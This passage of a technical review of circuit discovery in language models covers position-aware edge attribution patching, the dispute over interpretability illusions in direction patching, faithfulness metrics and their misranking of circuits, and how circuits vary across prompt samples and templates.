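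Haklay and colleagues measured how much this matters by scoring the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task with EAP. A ranking that lets positive and negative scores cancel across positions disagreed with one that uses absolute scores on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Summing the absolute scores over positions and keeping only the largest one gave rankings that disagreed on 17.5% of the top 1%. Applying one method to different samples of prompts produced only about 4% disagreement, so sampling noise does not explain these differences.

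Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the edges that attention creates between positions. To score the value that a head reads from an earlier token, Haklay and colleagues replace that one value vector with its corrupted version, recompute the head's output with the same attention weights, and score the change with the gradient, as in EAP. For a key or query vector, they also recompute the attention weights.

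On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because an ordinary circuit has to keep each of its edges at every position. But the smaller circuit is a more precise claim about where the computation happens.

This comparison was easy because every Greater-Than prompt had the same length and structure. When prompts vary in length, the fifth token may be a verb in one and part of a name in another, so averaging scores by position makes little sense. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, an arrangement they call a schema. "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span of a Greater-Than prompt, even though one is longer. The researchers add up an edge's scores within each span, then average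 the totals over prompts.

They wrote some schemas by hand and had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produce others. With either kind, position-aware circuits matched the model's top answer at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits did. The tasks were IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and IOI and a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B.

How a schema divides the prompt also affected the results. For Greater-Than, Claude first put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When Haklay and colleagues also told it which tokens most influenced the model's answer, it separated the last two digits from the first two, as the human schema did. At small circuit sizes, this second schema gave more faithful circuits than the first. On IOI in Llama-3-8B, Claude's schemas slightly outperformed the human one, perhaps because the human schema reflected what researchers knew about GPT-2 small.

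Schemas therefore reduce the problem, but positive and negative scores can still cancel within a span. A person or an automated method also has to decide where each span begins, and the spans must appear in the same order in every prompt.

Ignoring positions can also make two circuits look more alike than they are. If one circuit needs an edge at the second token and another needs it at the tenth, a method that ignores positions keeps the edge at both tokens in both circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists this as a limitation of its comparisons, since the circuits it compares keep or remove each edge at all positions at once.

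### Directions inside an activation

Even a single head's output at one position can carry several kinds of information, as the position and identity signals in the S-inhibition heads show. Many researchers think that models represent such features as directions in activation space. A direction is a particular weighted combination of the numbers in an activation, so it need not line up with any single neuron. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter computes

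patched activation = act(B) + (v · act(A) − v · act(B)) v.

Patching a direction v sets the activation's component along v to its value on prompt A and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is one way to find v. It uses gradient descent to look for a direction where patching has the desired effect on the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use the direction. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is

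output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3.

In a normal run, only unit 3 carries x to the output. Unit 1 varies with x but does not affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call unit 1's direction disconnected and unit 2's dormant.

Now suppose the experimenter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. The difference in unit 1 has activated unit 2, which is never active in a normal run, so the patch appears to succeed completely even though the direction does not encode x.

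Replacing units 1 and 2 completely would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1. The smaller patch has an effect that the larger one lacks because it combines parts of two activations in a way that neither input produces, so a finer unit does not always give a more cautious test.

Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common inside MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations do not affect the layer's output. DAS can combine one of these disconnected directions with a dormant direction because it searches only for an effect on the model's output.

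They report such a case on the IOI task. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues had concluded that the layer contributes very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that does seem to carry the position signal, and supported this finding with further tests of how the model uses the direction. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

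Their argument also applies to fact editing. They show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit that Meng and colleagues used to insert new facts into GPT-2 XL. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant route in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain why other researchers found that such edits succeed whether or not the edited layer seems to store the fact.

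### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, accept that these effects occur but reject the word "illusion". They see the effects as facts about how the network represents information, which a good method should be able to find.

Much of the reply concerns the test that Makelov and colleagues used to identify illusory directions. The test splits a direction into a part that the next set of weights can read and a part that they cannot. If patching the readable part alone has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction, the direction counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues show that, in the copying network, the test also classifies unit 3 as illusory, even though it is the route the network actually uses. Patching unit 3 changes the output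 by 4, but patching only its readable part changes it by 0.8.

This objection depends on whether the experimenter rescales the readable part to length 1 before patching. The effects in the copying network work out as follows:

| Direction | Full patch | Readable part, not rescaled | Readable part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 combined | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Unit 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

Without rescaling, unit 3 does even worse than the supposedly illusory direction, which supports Wu and colleagues. They write that the original code did rescale and that this would strengthen their objection, but in this network rescaling removes the difference, because both directions then pass. A network with only one output has only one readable direction, so this example can't show how well the rescaled test works in an MLP layer of GPT-2.

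Their more general point, which doesn't depend on the test, is that a direction isn't suspect just because later weights don't use part of it. Activations vary in many directions as the input changes, and some of that variation can lie in directions that later weights don't use. An ordinary patch of a whole component also copies a lot of unused information.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They measure success by the share of prompts on which the patched model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. For the MLP directions in the IOI experiment, this share was between 0.0% and 4.2%, while the unpatched model solved the task 91.6% of the time. In their own work on the language model Alpaca, the share was around 85%. They interpret 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure.

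Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the patch reduced the logit difference. This can differ sharply from the success rate, because a patch that lowered the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5 on every prompt would remove 86% of it without changing any answers. The MLP patches could therefore have had an effect despite their low success rates. But they rarely made GPT-2 behave as if the names had changed places, so this is a weaker example of an illusion than the copying network.

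The two groups disagree less than the reply's title suggests. Both accept the algebra and expect such directions to be common in MLP layers. They disagree about whether a route that becomes active only under intervention belongs in an explanation of the model. Makelov and colleagues want to know what the model does on ordinary inputs, and their warning holds for that question. A successful patch along a direction shows that an experimenter can control the output through that direction, but not that the model normally uses it. Wu and colleagues are more willing to treat such a route as part of the network's causal structure.

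An experimenter can get more evidence by also patching the whole component. If this has no effect but patching one direction within the component does, the direction may depend on a dormant route, or it may be one of two directions that carry the same information and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it unlikely that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Checking which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones read it would help distinguish the two cases.

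### Learned features

Researchers can also learn a large set of directions in advance instead of searching for one that changes a particular output. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each has a single meaning. Like node patching, patching a feature affects everything that uses the component's output, but it is meant to change only one piece of information.

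*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* raises the possibility that circuits made of features are more stable than circuits made of heads and MLP layers, but it calls this an open question and doesn't test features. If a head carries several kinds of information, an edge from that head can matter for different reasons on different prompts, and features could separate those reasons.

Finer units may not always be more stable. When Pomerants and colleagues changed how they corrupted protein sequences, the circuits contained mostly the same components but agreed less on individual neurons. Neurons aren't learned features, so this is only indirect evidence about features. Features also require the experimenter to train a dictionary first, and a different dictionary may divide the same activation differently.

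## Scoring a whole circuit

Whatever unit the researcher patches, the search ends with a circuit, and the researcher then needs to know how well it accounts for the behaviour. The usual measure is faithfulness. The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, runs the model on clean prompts, and divides the behaviour that remains by the full model's behaviour. With the logit difference, this gives

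faithfulness = (LD circuit / LD model) × 100%.

At a score of 100%, the circuit separates the two answers by as much as the model does. Above 100% it separates them by more, and below 0% it favours the wrong answer.

Other researchers use a slightly different ratio. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* first subtracts the corrupted run's value from both terms, as in the normalised patching effect:

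faithfulness = (LD circuit − LD corrupted) / (LD model − LD corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the model, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the circuit. The first formula gives 33% and the second gives 67%. The formulas give nearly the same score when the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, because the corrupted logit difference is then close to 0.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

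A circuit can score 100% and still omit components that the model uses, or include components that do nothing, so Wang and colleagues set three criteria. In the table, F(X) is the average logit difference when only the components in X stay intact, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and K is any set of components in the circuit.

| Criterion | Meaning | Formal test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit does the task as well as the model | F(C) is close to F(M) |
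| Completeness | The circuit contains everything the model uses for the task | F(C without K) is close to F(M without K), for every K |
| Minimality | The circuit contains nothing irrelevant to the task | For each component v, there is some K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score a lot |

Completeness is the hardest criterion to check, because the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search to make the circuit and the model behave differently. Their circuit did better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the most demanding tests.

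The formal tests don't always match the plain meanings. In a post from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, Niels and Iván illustrate this with two toy models. In the first, nodes A and B1 each do half of a task, and node B2 takes over from B1 only if B1 fails. In the second, node A does the whole task, while two other nodes always output −1 and +1 and so cancel out. Ablating a node sets its output to zero, and the full model scores 1.

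| Toy model | Circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | A, B1, B2 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backup | A, B1 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cancelling | A, −1, +1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancelling | A, +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Cancelling | A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the backup model, the circuit of A and B1 contains everything that runs on a normal prompt. It still fails the completeness test, because removing B1 damages the circuit but not the model. A complete circuit must therefore include every backup. Niels and Iván think this requirement is debatable. It makes sense for a researcher who wants to predict what the model will do when damaged, but less sense for one who wants to know how the model normally produces its answer.

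The cancelling model shows a weakness in the minimality test. The circuit with all three nodes passes, although removing both constant nodes would not change the output. It passes because the test checks one node at a time, and removing either constant node alone ruins the output. If the researcher treats the two constant nodes as one unit, the same circuit fails. Dividing a model more finely can therefore make a redundant circuit look minimal. Oddly, the researcher can also make the circuit of A and +1 complete by removing a node.

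Most studies report only faithfulness because testing completeness takes so much computation. *Demystifying Variance* says researchers would like to know whether the circuit and the model use the same algorithm, and it calls faithfulness a crude surrogate for that.

### The 87% figure for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit came from replacing the heads outside it with their means over sentences with three unrelated names. They computed a separate mean for each token position and template. Heads in the circuit stayed intact only at the positions where the circuit uses them. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test:

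| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Much higher, with an average close to 150% |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Score the two name orders separately | Higher when the subject comes first than when the indirect object does |
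| Compute the mean over more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts instead of dividing one average by another | Much higher |

Switching from ablating nodes to ablating edges matters most for the original claim, because that claim was about edges. Node ablation had also left intact some edges that are not in the circuit, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. The score was lower with these edges than without them, so their net effect must be to reduce the logit difference. In the Pythia models discussed earlier, keeping extra edges made incomplete circuits look nearly sufficient. Here it hid the opposite problem, that the circuit's edges alone produce a larger logit difference than the full model does.

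Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven examples per template, and a mean over about four prompts is enough to reproduce the 87%. The score may rise with more prompts because a mean over only a few still contains information about particular names, which biases the model towards particular wrong answers, while a mean over many only removes information. If this is right, part of the shortfall from 100% came from the small sample rather than from anything missing in the circuit.

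The two name orders are "Mary and John ... John" and "John and Mary ... John", and the answer to both is "Mary". The published percentage pools the two orders, even though the circuit behaves measurably differently on them.

An example shows the arithmetic behind the last row of the table. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues' method divides the circuit's average by the model's, which gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt before averaging gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. This result is higher because the model's logit difference on the second prompt is small, which makes that prompt's percentage large.

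Scores for single prompts also varied widely. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because a circuit can match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### Docstrings and sports players

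Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. The first completes Python docstrings in a four-layer model without MLP layers. Its discoverers found that the right answer had the highest logit 58% of the time with the circuit and 56% with the full model. They specified the circuit by its edges and token positions, but tested it by resampling the nodes outside it at all positions.

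Taking positions into account lowered the scores sharply, which suggests that important computation happens at positions the circuit leaves out. When edges were ablated, the scores depended heavily on the replacement value, with mean ablation scoring much higher than resampling. Miller and colleagues think the discoverers would have trusted their circuit less if they had ablated edges by resampling, and perhaps more if they had ablated edges with means.

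The original comparison of 58% with 56% is also weaker than it looks, because two systems with these accuracies could be right on largely different prompts. In the most extreme case, exactly one of the two would be right on 86% of prompts.

The second circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, is for recalling which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with means, the model answered correctly about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they resampled all the activations instead, it was never right, because the replacements always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, but it did far better under mean ablation.

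This shows why a score needs a baseline. A circuit that gets 33% right under mean ablation does no better than chance, but under resampling it has overcome a signal for the wrong sport on a third of the prompts. The result doesn't refute the original study, which set out to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to find a full circuit. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both kinds of replacement, as it should if the recall happens there.

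### Dividing by a small effect

*Demystifying Variance* offers a more reassuring explanation of the extreme scores on single prompts. It defines a prompt's effect as the value of the metric on the clean prompt minus its value on the corrupted prompt, and measures

unfaithfulness = |model's effect − circuit's effect| / |model's effect|.

A perfect circuit scores 0. The same gap between circuit and model can give very different results, depending on the size of the model's effect:

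| Model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 20 |

In the last row, the circuit's faithfulness is 2,100%, although its output is no further from the model's than in the first row. The model's output barely differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so almost any discrepancy between the circuit and the model is many times larger than that difference.

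To see whether real outliers arise in this way, the study examined how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. In one template, "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]", most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one scored about 20. The outlier remained when the study found a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt. The main cause was therefore not a poor fit between this prompt and a circuit based on edge scores averaged over many prompts.

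Prompts with high unfaithfulness tended to have a small effect in the full model. The gap between circuit and model before the division tended to grow with that effect, so the prompts with the worst scores were not generally those on which the two differed most.

Both trends held for most templates of three tasks, in GPT-2 small and a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Greater-Than was a partial exception because the gap first rose with the model's effect and then fell. The study's analysis of the gap on this task excludes prompts in the top 30% of the range of effects.

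A small circuit can also match the model on a single prompt by accident, then lose the match as it grows, even if its computation becomes more like the model's. For the outlier, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges but rose to around 80 with some larger circuits. To reduce this noise, the study also reports a pessimistic score, the highest unfaithfulness of any circuit at least as large as the one being scored.

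The study concludes that variation between prompts is largely benign. This seems right for the most alarming numbers, but the study's explanation does not resolve the whole problem. When the model's effect is small, the contributions of the most important edges shrink more than those of the rest, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges captures a smaller share of what produces the output.

If contributions are additive, the circuit's edges contribute 0.105 in the last row of the table and the edges outside it contribute −0.1. The circuit therefore leaves out half of the explanation for why the model is almost undecided on that prompt, although the extreme ratio exaggerates this failure.

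The study recommends adding up the effects across prompts before dividing the circuit's total by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did. This matches how most search algorithms average edge scores, and it stops a few prompts with tiny effects from dominating the result. However, it hides errors that cancel. If the model's effect is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 5 and 1, the ratio is 100%, even though the circuit is off by 2 logits on both. Reporting the average and largest absolute gaps in logits alongside the ratio would reveal these errors without dividing by small numbers.

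### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so how it ranks them can matter more than the exact percentages. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's, with lower divergence meaning higher faithfulness. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit's answer matched the model's or, for Greater-Than, how often the circuit gave a later year. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on this second measure.

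They first edited published circuits, replacing between one component and 75% of the components with others from outside the circuit. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and acronym completion in GPT-2 small, and docstring completion in the four-layer model. The table shows what share of edited-circuit pairs were misranked under each kind of ablation. The number in brackets is the average loss, in percentage points, in matching answers (or later years, for Greater-Than) from choosing the circuit with the better score.

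| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstrings | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Choosing the better Greater-Than circuit by its faithfulness score under zero ablation was no more accurate than chance, and the mistakes were serious. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when Geng and colleagues compared edited IOI circuits with the published one. It misranked only 3.9% of the pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

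They then compared circuits that search algorithms had found on the same four tasks. Besides ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, they used Edge-SP, which uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep. Both circuits in each pair came from the same method and task, and they ablated by resampling.

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss when misranked, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 |
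| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 |

These rates are high enough to matter in a search that makes many such choices, but the losses are small. Geng and colleagues tested each circuit with three sets of replacement activations per prompt. On a task with a one-token answer, that gives 300 answers, so a loss of 0.87 points is fewer than three answers. Some of these pairs may be in the wrong order only because the faithfulness score and the judgment of which circuit was better came from different sets of prompts.

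EAP-IG's high rate doesn't mean its circuits are poor, either. They gave a later year 99.7% of the time on Greater-Than and matched the model 98.1% of the time on IOI. Errors in ranking circuits by score are more likely when the circuits are almost equally good.

Changing the metric did not prevent misranking. With resampling and all four methods pooled, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the pairs, the probability difference 17.6% and the logit difference 16.4%. Across resampling, mean and zero ablation, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and the loss was at least five points in 144 of these.

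### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the model, so the components compute on inputs they would not otherwise get. One circuit may score better than another because these replacements disrupt it less, even if it is no closer to what the model does.

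They tested this on 100 pairs from the search algorithms that were misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals in some connections outside the circuits, then checked whether the better circuit now had the better score. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections per pair and counted a success only if the same selection also worked on the second set of prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 of them, they needed to restore only about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically those into a single component.

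This is good evidence that the replaced signals influence which circuit scores better, but weaker evidence that they distort an otherwise correct comparison. With 50 attempts, two closely matched circuits have many chances to swap ranks, so interpreting the result depends on knowing how often the same procedure would overturn a correct ranking. Restored signals can also perform part of the computation that the circuit is supposed to perform. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and present the restoration as a diagnosis, not as a better way to score circuits.

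### A standard that also depends on ablation

A larger difficulty is that Geng and colleagues also use ablation to judge which circuit is better. A circuit can't run alone because its components need input from the rest of the model, so the researchers supply that input by resampling when they check the circuit's answers. The misranking rates therefore compare two measurements made under ablation, and neither directly shows how the circuit behaves inside the intact model.

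This matters most for the large disagreements under zero and mean ablation. Miller and colleagues hold that the ablation partly defines the task. If so, a circuit that does well under zero ablation but badly under resampling is good at one task and poor at another. The 53.4% for Greater-Than then shows that the two tasks are very different, but not which is closer to what GPT-2 small does.

For resampling, the score and the standard use the same kind of ablation, so a difference between tasks can't explain the misranking. But KL divergence depends on the model's confidence in every possible token, while Geng and colleagues' standard depends only on the answer. In Geng and colleagues' test, the published IOI circuit matched the model's answers 99% of the time, but when Miller and colleagues ablated edges with means, its average logit difference was about one and a half times the model's. Such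 an overshoot doesn't change which name the circuit favors, but it can increase the KL divergence. Some pairs may therefore count as misranked because KL divergence reflects a real discrepancy that the answers don't show.

The standard tracks damage to known circuits. When Geng and colleagues replaced one edge of the IOI circuit, it still agreed with the model 99% of the time, but agreement fell to 48% when they replaced three quarters of the edges. The standard is less convincing for docstrings, where the published circuit matched the model's answers only 34% of the time. That circuit had looked as accurate as the model when its discoverers resampled nodes, so the low figure fits Miller and colleagues' finding that resampling edges gives a much less favourable result.

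The best evidence that a score can pick the wrong mechanism comes from ten small semi-synthetic models with known circuits, where the standard matters less. In one of them, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the known circuit and an edited copy, with an average loss of 61 points. The known circuit matched the model on 99.9% of answers, so losses this large can only mean that the edited copies scored better. One objection is that zero ablation also removes constant signals, and the known circuit doesn't include the parts that supply them. Even so, a researcher using the zero-ablation score to look for the known mechanism would usually have chosen a different circuit.

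Under resampling, a better KL score doesn't guarantee more matching answers, though the difference is usually small. Under zero ablation, the KL score can be a very poor guide both to matching answers under resampling and to a known mechanism. These findings don't support the broader claim that faithfulness favours circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour less well. All of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small and even smaller models.

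### Hypothesis tests and a common benchmark

A faithfulness score has no built-in threshold for when it is high enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) treat this as a statistical question in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. According to Geng and colleagues, the tests examine whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, localises that behaviour, and is minimal. Preservation alone would be too weak a criterion, because the whole model preserves its own behaviour perfectly without localising it.

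Suppose a test of preservation finds that the circuit has a larger logit difference than the model on 45 of 100 prompts and a smaller one on 55. If both outcomes were equally likely on every prompt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time, so the result gives little reason to think that the circuit is systematically weaker or stronger than the model. Each prompt counts once, however small the model's effect, which avoids the normalisation problem.

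But the test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is 5 logits too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the other half would pass. With 10,000 prompts, a circuit with a split of 4,900 to 5,100 would fail at the usual 5% level, even if every difference were tiny. The researcher still has to decide how large a difference matters and which ablation to use when measuring it.

Researchers often evaluate a new search method by counting how many edges of a published circuit it recovers. Miller and colleagues warn that this can mislead, as it did with the compiled Tracr models, if the published circuit came from a different kind of ablation.

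The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues instead provides common tests for locating circuits and for locating causal variables, which are intermediate quantities that a model represents, such as the position of a repeated name. Because the tasks, models and metrics are shared, two methods no longer get different results just because their developers set up the tests differently. A shared test can still rank two circuits in the wrong order, and that error then affects every method evaluated on it.

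## How circuits change with samples and templates

A search algorithm returns one circuit for the prompts it receives. Researchers usually call this the model's circuit for a task, which assumes that other prompts for the same task would give much the same edges. They can test this assumption by drawing new prompts from the same source or by rewording the task.

The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. Two ten-edge circuits that share eight edges have an index of 8/12, or 0.67.

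### Why prompts come from templates

Most circuit studies generate their prompts from templates, largely for practical reasons. Patching requires clean and corrupted prompts of equal length, so that every activation in one has a counterpart in the other. If the words in each slot also have a fixed number of tokens, each position plays the same role in every prompt, and the researcher can average position by position.

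The logit difference needs a right and a wrong answer of one token each, so researchers pick words that allow this. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, for example, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) use only sums whose operands and results are single tokens. A template lets the researcher change one slot without changing the rest of the sentence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* gives this as its reason for using templates.

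Templates hold everything outside the slots constant, so patching misses any component that responds only to the sentence frame. It also misses any component that the model needs only in other frames.

The Greater-Than template in *Demystifying Variance* is "The [noun] lasted from the year 13xy to the year 13", in which only the noun and the digits xy vary. We can't tell from a circuit found on this template whether the model handles "began in 1345 and ended in 13" the same way. More prompts from the template would make the average more precise, but it would still cover only one sentence structure.

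### Averaging over templates

Adding more templates may not solve the problem, because most search algorithms average each edge's score over all the prompts, and the average may not represent any single prompt.

Suppose a model uses edges P and Q to complete template A, and edges R and S to complete template B. Each edge's score is the amount it adds to the logit difference.

| Edge | Score on template A | Score on template B | Average |
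|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| S | 0 | 4 | 2 |

When the circuit is limited to two edges, a search on template A returns edges P and Q, and a search on template B returns R and S. Each circuit produces the full logit difference of 10 on its own template. A search on an equal mixture of the two templates returns P and R, which the model never uses together, and this circuit produces a logit difference of only 6 on either template.

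If the circuit is allowed four edges, the search on the mixture returns all four. This circuit scores 100% on both templates, but the score doesn't show that each template uses only half of it.

Rai and colleagues built such a mixture from two real tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists several objects and the box that holds each, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. The team used EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges.

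| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of its edges, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither, so it is mostly a combination of the two. The model has about a million edges, so a 5% limit is easily large enough to include both circuits. High faithfulness on a varied dataset is therefore no evidence that the model processes the whole dataset in one way.

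### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how much it would vary if someone repeated the study. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, one trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun.

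They varied the prompts in three ways. For a bootstrap, they sampled prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the existing prompts. After each change, they ran EAP-IG again, compared the circuits' edges, and measured what they call circuit error, which is how often a circuit's answer differed from the model's.

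They did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so their overall averages do not all cover the same tasks. In the table below, the last two columns are averages over only the five model-task combinations for which they report all three changes.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index, all combinations | Mean Jaccard index, same five | Mean circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
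| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than new data did. Méloux and colleagues infer that changing the prompts affects the general mechanism somewhat less than sampling noise affects the choice of individual edges.

The gap between the first two rows is odd, though, because in theory an average over a bootstrap sample varies about as much as an average over a new sample of the same size. The circuits also performed very differently. On IOI in the base Llama model, the error was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. Méloux and colleagues had both a ready-made IOI dataset and a program for generating new ones, so some of the gap may come from differences between these sources.

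They trace the instability to the scores of single edges. When they ablated edges one by one in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP's approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the search then applies a cut-off, so small changes in the averages move edges near the cut-off in or out of the circuit.

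The circuits also depended on the search settings. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small by varying the resampling method, the version of EAP, the replacement value, and the methods for combining scores and selecting edges. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. In the instruction-trained Llama model, they compared the circuits from seven settings with the median circuit for each task. The lowest Jaccard index was 0.09 for Greater-Than and 0.07 for IOI.

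These figures probably overstate how unstable a useful circuit would be. The search added edges only until some path connected the input to the output, whereas many studies add edges until the circuit reproduces most of the behaviour. Most of the resulting circuits had fewer than 35 edges, and a single differing edge lowers the index more in a small circuit. For example, two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an index of only 0.75.

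On IOI in the instruction-trained Llama model, the five settings that patched in corrupted activations gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges. The circuits had different edges, but each disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, which suggests that those edges hardly influenced the output.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error under bootstrap resampling. They also recommend justifying the search settings, testing others, and varying the strength of the corruption. When they corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts with noise, the amount of noise affected which edges the search found.

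They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight bootstrap results they list, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes, with a perfect 1.00, and its circuit has a single edge. Because the search requires a path from input to output, this edge must be the direct connection from the embeddings to the logits, which bypasses every head and MLP layer. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the circuit's size and faithfulness.

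### A steadier score for each edge

Better scoring can reduce the part of this variation that comes from approximation. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. The result can be wrong if the activation changes unevenly between blends. *Demystifying Variance* introduces conductance-based edge attribution patching, or CEAP, which pairs each gradient with the change in the activation at that step. For K steps from the corrupted to the clean input, with activation a and gradient g at each step, the scores are

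EAP-IG score = (a_K − a₀) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP score = g₀ · (a₁ − a₀) + g₁ · (a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1} · (a_K − a_{K−1}).

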